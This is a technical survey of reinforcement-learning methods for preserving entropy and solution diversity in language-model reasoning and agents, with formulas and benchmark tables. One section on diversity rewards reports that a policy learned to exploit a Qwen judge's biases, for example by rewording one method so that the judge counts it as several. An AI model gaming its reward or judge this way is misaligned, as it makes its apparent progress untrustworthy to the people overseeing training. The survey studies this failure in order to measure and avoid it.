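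### Changing the advantage

*Reasoning with Exploration* adds an entropy term to each token's advantage:

$$A'_t = A_t + \min\left(\alpha h_t,\ \frac{|A_t|}{\kappa}\right)$$

With its GRPO settings of $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\kappa = 2$, the advantage of a token with an entropy of 1 nat rises from 1 to 1.4 in a successful trajectory and from −1 to −0.6 in a failed one. The cap prevents the advantage from changing sign.

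Despite its name, this entropy-based advantage tends to lower entropy. The algorithm treats $h_t$ as a constant when it computes the gradient, so the term reinforces whichever token the policy chose at an uncertain point instead of rewarding the uncertainty itself. This makes that point less uncertain. In two runs with Clip-Higher, entropy at step 2,000 was 0.17 with the term and 0.34 without it. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, pass@256 still rose from 57.4% to 63.6% on AIME 2025, a difference of about two problems, but fell from 83.3% to 80.0% on AIME 2024, a difference of about one.

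REPO, from Petrenko and colleagues, does act against the fall in entropy. It subtracts a multiple of how far the chosen token's log-probability lies above the average for that position:

$$A'_t = A_t - \beta\left(\ln \pi(y_t) - \mathbb{E}_v[\ln \pi(v)]\right)$$

Success therefore reinforces likely tokens less and rare tokens more. A controller doubles the strength of this term when entropy is below its initial level, halves it when entropy is above that level, and can reverse its sign if entropy stays too high. One version is equivalent to an entropy bonus but needs only the log-probability of the sampled token, so it saves the memory of storing scores for the whole vocabulary. Like the bonus, it favours unlikely tokens whether or not they are useful.

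### Comparing the methods in one set-up

The results above come from different training recipes, so the gains are not comparable. Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with most of these methods on the same data. The table gives each method's final entropy and its average score on five mathematics benchmarks, with 64 samples per problem.

| Method | Final entropy | Accuracy | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
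| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| Entropy-based advantage | 0.017 | 45.5% | 71.0% |
| Dropping random tokens with positive advantages | 0.058 | 44.9% | 73.1% |
| Positive-Advantage Reweighting, target 0.2 | 0.187 | 45.7% | 73.2% |
| Adaptive bonus, target 0.2 | 0.197 | 43.1% | 72.1% |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5% | 74.4% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 75.8% |
| Clip-Higher | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |

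Final entropy varies by a factor of more than 30, while accuracy varies by at most 2.6 points. The gains are in pass@64. With Clip-Cov, pass@64 rose from 90.8% to 95.8% on MATH500 and from 55.5% to 62.5% on Minerva, increases too large to come from chance successes on a few problems.

Clip-Higher finished with more than twice the entropy of Clip-Cov but a lower pass@64, so more entropy did not mean a higher score. Dropping random tokens with positive advantages matched Clip-Cov's accuracy but kept less entropy and had a lower pass@64, so choosing tokens by covariance seems to help. The rankings by entropy and accuracy also differed in Yu and colleagues' experiments. One method's entropy fell close to zero early in training, but its seven-billion-parameter model solved 71.0% of MATH500.

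### Entropy over the whole run

Petrenko and colleagues argue that entropy throughout training matters more than final entropy. In their experiments on AppWorld and AIME with Qwen3 models, runs that lost entropy early did worse, while runs whose entropy differed only in the last few steps did about equally well. A policy that explores widely and then narrows may therefore lose little performance, but restoring entropy at the end can't make up for the trajectories the policy didn't sample after an earlier collapse.

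One of their supporting plots shows that test accuracy rises with the entropy accumulated up to each checkpoint, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. Accumulated entropy can only grow as training continues, and accuracy usually grows too, so the two would be correlated even if neither affected the other. Comparing runs at the same step avoids this problem, although those runs also differ in their algorithms.

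Their test of further training is more convincing. They trained Qwen3-8B on AIME problems and then on AppWorld, and also in the opposite order, with three seeds each. In both orders, policies trained with GRPO learned poorly in the second stage, while those trained with DAPO and REPO kept improving. So entropy control is most worthwhile when a model will go through another round of reinforcement learning.

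The highest AppWorld scores at the time came from training without entropy control. After a switch to FP16, RLOO with one update per batch took Qwen3-32B to 79% on the normal test set and 71% on the harder one. Rounding errors can't distort clipping in this setup, because no clipping occurs with one update per batch, so FP16 probably helped by bringing the sampler's and the trainer's probabilities closer together.

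### Entropy explosion

Entropy explosion is the opposite failure, in which entropy grows until it stops helping the policy learn. When Wu, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with Clip-Higher, entropy spiked between steps 10 and 80, then stayed high and volatile after step 100 while accuracy levelled off. Most of the growth was in trajectories with negative advantages. Updates on these trajectories tend to raise entropy, and they are common on hard problems, where most attempts fail.

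Their remedy, Quantile Advantage Estimation, replaces GRPO's baseline with the $K$-quantile of the group's rewards. When rewards are 0 or 1 and $p$ is the group's success rate, the baseline is

$$b = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } p \le 1-K \\ 1 & \text{if } p > 1-K \end{cases}$$

The default $K$ is 0.4, which puts the threshold at a success rate of 60%. In the group of eight attempts at 17 × 24, three were correct, so the baseline is 0. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the three correct attempts an advantage of 2.07 and the five failures zero. If six attempts had been correct, the baseline would be 1, the correct attempts would get zero and the two failures would get −2.31. The policy therefore learns only from successes when a problem is hard, which restrains entropy, and only from failures when it is easy, which preserves entropy. About 80% of trajectories have no effect on the update.

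Wu, Huang and colleagues recommend a $K$ of 0.4 when entropy is too high and 0.6 when it is too low. Added to Clip-Higher, their method raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 39.7% to 48.2%, but pass@16 only from 71.2% to 71.6%. Added to KL-Cov, it barely changed accuracy on that benchmark but raised pass@16 from 73.0% to 77.1%. They conclude that the choice of baseline matters more than token-level controls, though their ablation suggests that the two interact. With the upper clipping limit at 0.28, ignoring failures on hard problems gave nearly the full benefit, while at 0.20, ignoring successes on easy problems mattered more.

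### What to try first

1. **Fix the numerics.** Compute probability ratios at 32-bit precision, and check that the sampler and trainer agree. If they don't, try FP16.
2. **Try one update per batch.** In the set-up of Xu and colleagues this took slightly less time per batch than eight updates (149 seconds against 158). In large distributed systems it can be slower, because sampling has to wait for each update.
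3. **If the run needs several updates per batch, raise the upper clipping limit** to between 0.26 and 0.28.
4. **If entropy still collapses and held-out pass@k falls with it, add one more control.** Clip-Cov has the best pass@64 in the comparison by Jin and colleagues. A method with a target, such as ADAPO or REPO, is safer for a long run.
5. **If entropy climbs while accuracy stays flat, reverse course.** Lower the upper limit, reduce any bonus, or try a quantile baseline with $K$ at 0.4.

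Held-out pass@1 and pass@k are useful to track during training, as is token entropy plotted separately for successful and failed trajectories. Changes in response length, the share of responses that reach the token limit, and the share of answers in the required format are early signs of an entropy explosion. The share of groups with both successes and failures shows whether the model still has anything to learn from. Saving checkpoints often helps because a run can fail within a few hundred steps.

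Entropy can recover without useful diversity recovering. Spreading 1% of the probability over random tokens would raise the entropy of the two-token example by half without adding any new method. In the Clip-Higher run of Wu, Huang and colleagues, entropy stayed high while the words at the most uncertain positions became less varied. Early in training these words included "wait" and "perhaps", but by step 80 they were mostly formulaic words such as "so" and "let". To find out whether useful diversity has survived, researchers can compare PCMD, or the number of approaches among a fixed number of correct samples, with the same measure at the starting checkpoint.

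## Training for several correct solutions

Entropy controls act on tokens whether or not they lead to a correct answer. Another group of methods changes how strongly training reinforces each correct solution. We can compare these methods on a problem where the policy gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.08 and 0.02 to three correct solution modes, A, B and C, and 0.4 to wrong answers. The success rate is 0.6, and PCMD is 0.29 because A makes up five-sixths of the correct outputs. For now, we treat each mode as a single output with its own logit.

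Under GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, all three modes have an advantage of 0.4. Multiplying by their probabilities gives expected logit updates of 0.2, 0.032 and 0.008 times the step size, so A's expected update is 25 times C's. C is also missing from 72% of groups of 16, and a method that reweights sampled trajectories can't reinforce a mode that wasn't sampled.

### Rewarding success within k attempts

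Pass@k training maximises $1-(1-P)^k$, where $P$ is the success rate. Its gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by $k(1-P)^{k-1}$. The gating method for overtraining weights problems by the same factor. With $k = 4$, this factor is 0.26 in the example, so the three updates shrink to 0.051, 0.008 and 0.002, and A still gains 25 times as much as C. On a problem with a success rate of 0.1, the factor is 2.9.

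The objective therefore moves effort from easy problems to hard ones. This slows the narrowing on problems the policy already solves, but four copies of A still earn as much as a set containing A, B and C. MaxRL has the same limitation because it divides the advantage by the group's success rate, which favours hard problems but doesn't distinguish between correct modes.

In experiments by Lochab and colleagues on three models, pass@k training, compared with GRPO, raised average pass@64 by 0.2 to 3.1 points but lowered pass@1 by 4.7 to 6.7 points. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* that such objectives can give a correct solution no reward, which makes the gradient noisier. Training collapsed when they used one version on Countdown.

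### Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization

Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO) adds an explicit preference for balance. Let $q$ be the distribution over correct outputs, here 0.83, 0.13 and 0.03, and let $u$ be the uniform distribution over them. The objective is

$$\ln P - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(u \,\|\, q)$$

Its only optimum is a policy that is always right and uses every correct output equally often. In the gradient, each correct output has the weight

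$$w_i = (1-\tau)\,q_i + \tau\,u_i$$

With $\tau = 0.5$, the weights for A, B and C are 0.58, 0.23 and 0.18, so A's weight is about 3 times C's instead of 25 times.

The algorithm applies these weights by redistributing GRPO's advantage among the correct trajectories in a group, keeping the total the same. This weakens the guarantee. GRPO's advantage is zero when every trajectory in a group is correct, so a policy that always succeeds receives no push towards balance. In the three-mode example, the redistribution also multiplies the rate of concentration by $1-\tau$, so A's logit still rises faster than C's for any $\tau$ below 1. The exact gradient of the objective would instead favour C whenever $\tau$ exceeded the failure rate of 0.4.

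Long outputs also cause a problem because the algorithm estimates the uniform part by weighting each correct trajectory by the inverse of its probability. If two trajectories have log-probabilities of −300 and −310, the second gets about 22,000 times the weight of the first. Nearly all of the uniform part then goes to the least likely trajectory in the group, which may just be the longest.

Lochab and colleagues trained each model on about 10,000 competition problems. The table gives pass@1 / pass@64 averaged over five mathematics benchmarks. It also gives the average share of equations in a correct solution that appear in no other correct solution to the same problem.

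| Method | DeepSeek-1.5B | DeepSeek-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Equation diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.8 / 74.8 | 47.4 / 79.7 | 34.1 / 68.4 | 0.182 |
| Pass@k training | 35.1 / 77.9 | 42.7 / 79.9 | 28.8 / 71.1 | 0.187 |
| Entropy-based advantage | 40.1 / 75.5 | 46.4 / 83.1 | 32.1 / 72.4 | 0.181 |
| UCPO | 39.7 / 78.3 | 47.6 / 83.3 | 33.9 / 73.2 | 0.215 |

UCPO had the best average pass@64 on all three models and lost little pass@1 on the two larger ones. Its largest gain over GRPO, 13 points for Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024, equals four problems. UCPO also raised equation diversity, which is useful evidence because it doesn't optimise this measure, but the measure can count a rearranged equation as new. On ModeBench, where the checker identifies modes, d'Aliberti and colleagues found no consistent gain from UCPO, though they did not tune it for the benchmark.

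### Differential Smoothing

Differential Smoothing gives unlikely trajectories a bonus if they are correct and a penalty if they are wrong. Gai and colleagues start from the reverse-KL optimum given earlier, with a penalty of strength $\beta$. Adding a bonus of $-\gamma \ln \pi_{\text{base}}(y)$ to the reward for correct outputs changes their optimal probabilities to

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)^{1-\gamma/\beta}\,e^{1/\beta}$$

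If $\gamma$ is half of $\beta$, the exponent is one half. The square roots of 0.5, 0.08 and 0.02 are in the ratio 5 : 2 : 1, so C's share of correct outputs rises from 3% to 12.5%.

The reason for restricting the bonus to correct outputs becomes clear when there are many ways to be wrong. Suppose the 0.4 consists of 40 different wrong answers with a probability of 0.01 each, and set $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.25$:

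| Objective | Success rate | Shares of A, B and C | PCMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty only | 92% | 0.83 / 0.13 / 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Bonus for all unlikely outputs | 68% | 0.63 / 0.25 / 0.13 | 0.53 |
| Bonus for unlikely correct outputs | 95% | 0.63 / 0.25 / 0.13 | 0.53 |

A bonus for all unlikely outputs also rewards rare wrong answers. Restricting the bonus to correct outputs avoids this. It also raises success slightly, because the bonus, $-\ln \pi$, is positive and so increases the reward for any correct answer.

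Gai and colleagues prove in general that, for any bonus applied to all outputs, some bonus applied only to correct outputs does at least as well on both success and diversity while staying within the same distance of the base model. The proof assumes that the reward of every trajectory is known during training. The diversity inequality in the printed theorem is reversed relative to the paper's definition, which looks like a misprint.

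Their explanation of why diversity collapses is less convincing. They name two biases: training is more likely to find and reward common correct trajectories, and it raises the probability of each rewarded trajectory in proportion to its base probability. But only the first bias narrows the correct set in their model, because proportional increases leave the shares unchanged, as the first row of the table shows.

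The algorithm, DS-GRPO, adds $-\gamma_p \ln \pi(y)$ to the advantage of each correct trajectory and $+\gamma_n \ln \pi(y)$ to that of each incorrect one, where $\pi$ is the policy that generated the batch. On Countdown, with $\gamma_p = 0.03$ and $\gamma_n = 0.01$, pass@k rose by about 4% at every $k$. Across the mathematics benchmarks, pass@1 rose by 0.2 to 2.9 points over GRPO and pass@64 by 0.5 to 6.7. In a comparison that extended to 8,192 attempts, GRPO ended 3.8 points below the base model and DS-GRPO 1.6 points above it. Using both terms worked better than using either alone.

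They also measured when an ordinary entropy bonus helps:

| Task | Correct solutions per problem | Effect of the bonus on pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 1.5 | −9.0% |
| Mathematics | 3.7 | −6.0% |
| Countdown with three numbers | 6.5 | +1.0% |
| Countdown | 15.7 | +3.4% |

The pattern fits the idea that variety helps when problems have many solutions, but the four tasks also differ in other ways. In addition, the main evidence for DS-GRPO is pass@k, which does not measure diversity among correct solutions.

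### Penalties that keep the reference model's solutions

A forward KL penalty, $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, protects rare modes because its pull on a mode doesn't weaken as the mode disappears. Its gradient moves each logit by $\beta(\pi_{\text{ref},i} - \pi_i)$. Suppose training has moved the probabilities of A, B and C from 0.5, 0.08 and 0.02 to 0.97, 0.02 and 0.0002. The forward penalty pulls C up by $0.0198\beta$, about 19 times as strongly as the reverse penalty, whose pull shrinks with C's current probability. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) calls the choice between such penalties "a neglected key to mitigating diversity collapse" in its subtitle.

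In practice, a forward penalty requires sampling outputs from the reference model and training the policy to keep them likely. In the example, 40% of those outputs are wrong. Keeping only the correct ones removes the errors but still trains the policy toward the reference model's shares of 0.83, 0.13 and 0.03. UCPO's penalty has the same direction but replaces the reference model with a uniform target. Lochab and colleagues chose this direction because the gradient of the reverse version is weighted by $q$, so it does little to raise the modes where $q$ is smallest.

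A penalty that keeps the policy close to the initial policy works best when the initial policy already produces varied solutions. d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B using Dr. GRPO with a KL penalty towards the initial policy, and tried six penalty strengths. On meal planning, the initial policy had a PCMD of 0.91, and training with the strongest penalty gave a PCMD of 0.93 and a pass@8 of 0.83. On equation solving, the same strength gave a PCMD of only 0.10 and lowered pass@8 to 0.21, while a method that replays stored solutions had a pass@8 of 0.82.

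### VEPO's gradient weight

VEPO, from Fu and colleagues, adds effective entropy to the GRPO objective with a coefficient of 0.0001. Following the gradient of effective entropy gives each correct trajectory the weight

$$-(1 + \ln \pi(y \mid x))$$

and each incorrect trajectory a weight of zero. If A, B and C were single outputs, their weights would be −0.31, 1.53 and 2.91. The term would lower A and raise B and C, which is the intended redistribution. The weight changes sign at a probability of $1/e$, or 0.37.

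Real trajectories never come near that probability. Suppose each mode can be written in many ways, which adds 300 nats of surprise to any particular trajectory. The weights become 299.7, 301.5 and 302.9. C's weight is only 1% larger than A's, but the policy samples A 25 times as often, so A's total push is still almost 25 times C's. So for a typical trajectory, the term mostly adds reward for being correct.

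It adds somewhat more for unlikely trajectories, but an unlikely trajectory doesn't necessarily use a rare method. The difference between A and C is $\ln 25$, or 3.2 nats, whereas random choices of wording alone had a standard deviation of 21 nats in the earlier example of a 1,000-token output. DS-GRPO has the same problem if its bonus uses whole-trajectory probabilities. At $\gamma_p = 0.03$, any correct trajectory with 100 nats of surprise gets a bonus of 3, several times the GRPO advantage of 0.82 in the example.

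Fu and colleagues show that, under idealised conditions, VEPO's objective is highest when all correct trajectories are equally likely. This optimum also favours methods that can be worded in more ways. If A had 1,000 possible wordings and C had 10, a policy that chose uniformly among correct trajectories would use A about 100 times as often as C. UCPO's uniform target has the same weakness unless its outputs are grouped by method.

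Fu and colleagues ran a control that helps separate the two effects by giving every correct trajectory the same extra weight, regardless of its probability. The table shows accuracy, then pass@32, each averaged over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 48.4 / 70.1 | 58.9 / 77.2 |
| Same extra weight for every correct trajectory | 49.2 / 70.8 | 59.9 / 77.7 |
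| VEPO | 50.6 / 71.6 | 61.1 / 78.5 |

The constant weight produced 36% of VEPO's accuracy gain in the smaller model and 45% in the larger one, so the weight's dependence on probability also contributes. Dividing by response length hardly changed the results for the larger model (61.2 / 78.6), so the benefit probably doesn't come from favouring long responses.

VEPO also has more direct evidence of diversity than most competing methods. In the comparison at eight correct samples per problem, described earlier, its solutions fell into 2.68 clusters on average, against 2.31 for GRPO, a difference of 0.37 (95% interval 0.24 to 0.50). A second embedding model gave a difference of 0.31, and comparing solutions of similar length gave 0.34. The researchers calibrated the clustering on 600 pairs labelled by two people, and on separate pairs its precision was 0.88 and its recall 0.84. They did not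 report a cluster count for the constant-weight control, so the gain could come partly from the extra reward for correct answers.

### Rewarding solutions for being different

Some methods give a trajectory extra reward for differing from others in its group. DQO rewards distance between embeddings. DIVER has two versions. One rewards differences in wording, measured by BLEU, and the other rewards distinct equations. In the three-mode example, a group might contain eight solutions that use A and one that uses B. The policy could earn more diversity reward by finding C, but rewording A is much easier.

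In June 2026, Lee and colleagues tested whether this happens. They trained Qwen2.5 base models with three billion and seven billion parameters for 100 steps, then used GPT-5.2 to count the different approaches in 16 correct solutions to each of 150 problems. The pass@1 scores are for OlympiadBench.

| Training | 3B pass@1 | 3B approaches | 7B pass@1 | 7B approaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2% | 2.302 | 19.1% | 1.956 |
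| GRPO | 27.8% | 1.786 | 37.1% | 1.761 |
| DQO | 26.5% | 1.853 | 31.9% | 1.508 |
| DIVER, wording | 28.2% | 1.519 | 38.4% | 1.524 |
| DIVER, equations | 29.3% | 1.884 | 39.4% | 1.573 |

All three methods left the seven-billion-parameter model with fewer approaches than plain GRPO did. Results for the smaller model were mixed, with DQO and the equation version of DIVER leaving slightly more approaches than GRPO. No method preserved as many approaches as the base model had.

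DIVER maintained the quantities it rewards. Between steps 25 and 100, wording diversity rose, but 81% of the increase came from greater variation among solutions that used the same approach. Equation diversity followed a similar pattern.

Lee and colleagues then tried rewarding diversity of approach directly. During training of the smaller model, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge clustered the correct trajectories in each group by approach. A trajectory in a cluster of $n$ earned a diversity reward of $1/\sqrt{n}$. Two other runs used variants of this formula. Eight solutions that used approach A would earn 0.35 each. If the policy wrote them so that the judge split them into two clusters of four, each would earn 0.50, even though they all still used the same method.

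| Training | Approaches found by GPT-5.2 | Approaches found by the Qwen judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.302 | 2.031 |
| GRPO | 1.786 | 1.702 |
| Reward of $1/\sqrt{n}$ | 1.426 | 1.657 |
| Smoothed version | 1.499 | 1.786 |
| Reward of $1/n$ | 1.492 | 1.708 |

GPT-5.2 found fewer approaches in each of the three models trained on the Qwen judge's rewards than in the GRPO model. It also found fewer approaches in those three models than the Qwen judge did, although it had found more than the Qwen judge in the base and GRPO models. Lee and colleagues conclude that the policy learned to exploit the Qwen judge's biases.

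The reversal alone is not decisive, because Claude Sonnet 5, which took no part in the training, also found fewer approaches than GPT-5.2 in the base model and more in an RL-trained one. The failure to improve is clearer, because the best run beat GRPO by less than 0.1 approaches even according to the judge that set the reward. The experiment covers only one model size, and a stronger judge or a larger policy might give a different result.

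### Replaying one example of each mode

The reweighting methods above can only reinforce C when the policy samples it. Re:Max, from d'Aliberti and colleagues, needs to see C only once. It works as follows:

1. The checker labels each correct trajectory with its solution mode.
2. When a mode first appears for a training problem, the algorithm stores one example in that problem's buffer. It ignores later examples of the same mode, and a buffer holds up to 16 modes.
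3. Each update adds a loss on every example in one buffer, and the algorithm takes the buffers in turn.

For a buffer $\mathcal{B}$ with examples $e_c$ of length $|e_c|$, the replay loss is

$$L_{\text{replay}} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{B}} \frac{\ln \pi(e_c \mid x)}{|e_c|}$$

Fresh trajectories still train the policy through MaxRL. A companion method, Re:Dr, combines the same replay loss with Dr. GRPO.

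If C's probability stays at 0.02, there is a 92% chance that eight groups of 16 samples will include it at least once. Once C has been sampled, A, B and C each have a third of the replay loss, however rarely the policy samples C. In the simple model, the replay loss moves their logits in proportion to −0.17, 0.25 and 0.31 respectively, so it shrinks A's lead instead of only slowing its growth. The replay loss does not help a mode that the policy never samples.

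The table shows the effect of adding replay, averaged over ModeBench's five kinds of problem. Almost every figure comes from five training seeds.

| Model | pass@8, Dr. GRPO | PCMD, Dr. GRPO | pass@8, MaxRL | PCMD, MaxRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +0.34 | +0.29 | +0.31 | +0.30 |
| Falcon3-1B | +0.44 | +0.27 | +0.13 | +0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.28 | +0.13 | +0.15 | +0.09 |

The gains in pass@8 are large partly because some runs without replay did very badly. In a single pair of runs with Qwen2.5-7B on equation solving, MaxRL finished with no correct answers in 4,096 attempts, while Re:Max reached a pass@8 of 0.74. Re:Max's PCMD was only 0.02, so replay kept the model able to solve the problems, but not in several ways. On graph colouring, replay raised both pass@8 (from 0.40 to 0.82) and PCMD (from 0.06 to 0.35). On meal planning, replay made little difference to success, and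 PCMD fell slightly.

Replaying the policy's past successes without balancing the modes raised average PCMD on the smallest model from 0.004 to 0.133. Re:Dr reached 0.372, so rehearsing past successes accounts for about a third of its gain. With the same buffers, weighting the modes equally gave 0.32 more modes per eight samples than weighting each mode by how often the policy had sampled it, with no clear difference in pass@8.

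Among methods that favour variety within the current group, GAPO came closest to Re:Max, raising average PCMD by 0.23 compared with 0.32. GAPO gives a larger reward to successes whose mode is rare in the group, and it was by far the best on meal planning. SetPO, which rewards each trajectory's contribution to the group's semantic diversity, raised PCMD by 0.07. Neither GAPO nor SetPO was tuned for ModeBench.

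Replay defines modes in training by the same rule that PCMD uses in testing, although the test problems are new. The comparison with coarser rules showed that the gain on programming problems depends heavily on this rule. A practical test gives some independent support for replay. The researchers took eight answers from each policy and then withdrew an option, such as a colour or an ingredient. Policies trained with replay were more likely to have an answer that still worked.

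On ordinary mathematics problems, a checker that tests only the final answer treats all correct solutions as one mode, so the buffer holds one example per problem. Re:Dr still raised pass@32 on OlympiadBench from 0.546 to 0.620, nearly the base model's 0.628. This gain can't come from balancing different solution methods. Adding replay to MaxRL made little difference in this setting.

### Choosing between the methods

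The changes in pass@1 below are in percentage points and are measured against GRPO, except for replay, which is measured against Dr. GRPO. They come from different benchmarks and training recipes, so they show the direction of the effect better than its relative size across methods.

| Method | What it needs besides a correctness check | Change in pass@1 | Diversity measure other than the one optimised |
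|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@k training | Nothing | −4.7 to −6.7 | Equation diversity barely rose |
| UCPO | Trajectory probabilities | −2.0 to +0.2 | Equation diversity rose by 18% |
| Differential Smoothing | Trajectory probabilities | +0.2 to +2.9 | Mainly pass@k, which does not isolate diversity |
| VEPO | Trajectory probabilities | +2.2 | Clusters among eight correct samples rose by 16% |
| DQO and DIVER | An embedding model or text comparison | −5.2 to +2.3 | Approaches fell at 7B; mixed at 3B |
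| Judge reward | A judge during training | +1.6 to +1.9 | Approaches fell according to a second judge |
| Replay with Dr. GRPO | Mode labels and stored examples | +0.4 to +7.8 on mathematics | More answers survived the withdrawal of an option |

No model trained in these experiments had more than about eight billion parameters, and the strongest evidence for replay comes from models with three billion or fewer. Larger models may start with more usable modes, or may more easily satisfy a diversity reward by rewording the same solution.

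When a program can identify the modes, replay is the best-supported choice. For free-form mathematics, VEPO has the strongest direct evidence of producing more varied solutions, and UCPO is a reasonable alternative when pass@k matters most. Either is worth testing against a control that gives every correct trajectory the same extra weight, using a judge not involved in training to count the distinct approaches.

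## Measuring diversity in agents that act over many steps

An agent's trajectory alternates between text the model writes and replies from its environment, such as command output, web pages or camera images. This makes diversity harder to measure, because a score can rise when the replies are unpredictable or when the model words the same action differently.

### Whose tokens enter the entropy

Let $a_t$ be the model's action at step $t$, $o_t$ the environment's reply, and $h_t$ everything before the action. The chain rule splits the entropy of the whole trajectory into two sums:

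$$H(\text{trajectory}) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t H(a_t \mid h_t)\Big] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t H(o_t \mid h_t, a_t)\Big]$$

The first sum is the policy's uncertainty and the second is the environment's. An entropy figure for the policy should therefore average over only the tokens the model generated. The model also has a next-token distribution at every position in the environment's replies, but its entropy there measures the model's uncertainty about the environment rather than about what to do.

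Including the environment's replies in the entropy average can hide a collapse in the policy's entropy. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) trained agents on recorded terminal sessions in which replies made up about 45% of the tokens. Suppose that, with the same share of replies, a model's entropy averages 0.3 nats on its own tokens and 1.0 on the replies, for a pooled average of 0.615. If training cuts the entropy on the model's own tokens by two-thirds, to 0.1, the pooled average falls by only 18%, to 0.505.

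Tool replies affect the measured entropy even when their tokens are excluded from the calculation. *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization* (2025) found that the entropy of the model's own tokens rose sharply in the first 10 to 50 tokens after a tool call, and rose more after search results than after Python output. In *Watermarking LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), entropy tended to peak at the start of each action. An agent's average token entropy could therefore fall because it learns to search less often, even if it doesn't become more certain at any given point.

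### Randomness in the environment

A policy that always opens the top search result has no randomness, so its own entropy is zero. But if the search engine puts one of four pages at the top with equal probability, repeated runs will open different pages, and the entropy of the action sequence will be $\ln 4$.

The best remedy is to start every run from the same state and make the environment deterministic. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, did this with ten simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input. Where that isn't possible, researchers can score every checkpoint on the same recorded histories. Zhang and colleagues measured the entropy of two policies on their own trajectories (0.779 and 0.716) and on 200 shared ones (0.755 and 0.719). The gap was smaller on the shared trajectories, so part of the original gap came from the policies getting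 into different situations.

### Different text, same effect

Suppose a web server and a database both try to use port 8080, and moving either one to port 9090 solves the problem. Three attempts succeed:

| Attempt | First command | Second command | Third command |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | `cd /srv/app` | `sed -i 's/8080/9090/' server.conf` | `./restart.sh` |
| B | `cd /srv; cd app` | `perl -pi -e 's/8080/9090/' server.conf` | `bash restart.sh` |
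| C | `cd /srv/app` | `sed -i 's/8080/9090/' database.conf` | `./restart.sh` |

Attempts A and B have no command in common, but they leave the machine in the same state after every step. Attempts A and C differ by only one word, but they solve the problem in different ways. A text comparison wrongly rates A as more similar to C than to B. Comparing program names produces the same error, since A and C run the same programs in the same order. Grouping the attempts by the files they leave behind correctly identifies two solutions, one shared by A and B and the other used by C.

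Grouping responses by action splits the entropy of the text into the entropy of the action plus the entropy of the wording given the action. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this to set a lower bound on action entropy. If a response has 60 nats of entropy and wording accounts for at most 59, at least 1 nat must come from the choice of action. But if the best known upper limit on wording is 65 nats, the bound falls below zero and is useless. It's usually easier to extract the actions and count them.

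*RAGEN-2* (2026) describes "template collapse", in which an agent's reasoning has little to do with the input but still varies from sample to sample, so its entropy stays high. Performance correlated much more strongly with the mutual information between input and reasoning than with entropy. This mutual information measures how well the task can be identified from the reasoning.

### Practical choices

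| Measure | How to compute it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy over actions | Restart the agent several times from one saved state and group its responses by the action they execute | Differences that only appear over several steps |
| Variation in openings | Compare the first few commands across attempts | Anything that changes later |
| Distance between visited states | Compare what the agent observed over time | Differences that the state representation doesn't capture |
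| Trajectory descriptors | Choose a feature that matters, such as places visited, and compare its values | Any feature nobody chose |

How similar an agent's runs look depends heavily on which part of them is compared. Yagubyan ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between runs averaged 0.87 for the sequence of tools and 0.69 for the arguments given to them. The final replies matched word for word less than 5% of the time. In 60% of cases where runs diverged, they did so in the first two steps. But even the hard tasks averaged only three tool calls, so this is little evidence that checking only the openings would work for long trajectories.

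Agents with more consistent tool sequences tended to succeed more often. However, *GraphACM* (2026) found high consistency on some tasks that the agent never solved, so success still needs to be measured separately.

### Terminal-Bench: the same procedure, executed differently

Developers usually fine-tune agents to imitate only the commands in recorded sessions. In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested whether also training the model to predict the terminal's replies affects later reinforcement learning. The table compares four of their eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 policies on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, with 16 attempts per task. Self-entropy is the average token entropy on the policy's own trajectories, and opening diversity measures variation in the first three commands.

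| Training | Self-entropy | Opening diversity | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands and replies together, then GRPO | 0.779 | 0.797 | 11.0% | 27.0% |
| Commands only, then GRPO with reply prediction | 0.794 | 0.772 | 9.6% | 25.8% |
| Commands only, then GRPO | 0.716 | 0.760 | 12.3% | 23.6% |
| Replies, then commands, then GRPO | 0.684 | 0.723 | 11.9% | 23.6% |

The two policies with higher self-entropy had more varied openings and higher pass@16, but lower pass@1. The largest gap in pass@16 was three tasks. A fifth policy had the highest self-entropy (0.804) but a pass@16 of only 24.7%, so high entropy alone wasn't enough for a high pass@16. Raising the temperature of the commands-only GRPO policy until its entropy matched the first policy's also didn't help it solve any additional tasks.

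Few of the extra successes came from new strategies. Language model judges found 1.5 to 1.9 strategies per solved task, with little difference between training methods. In a blinded review of 12 successes on tasks where the methods differed, eight came from less correlated executions of the same high-level procedure, two from trying other parameter values, and two from persistence. On one task, every policy tried to start a virtual machine in the same general way. In the successful attempt, the policy raised the memory from 128 to 512 and then to 1,024 megabytes, and the machine booted.

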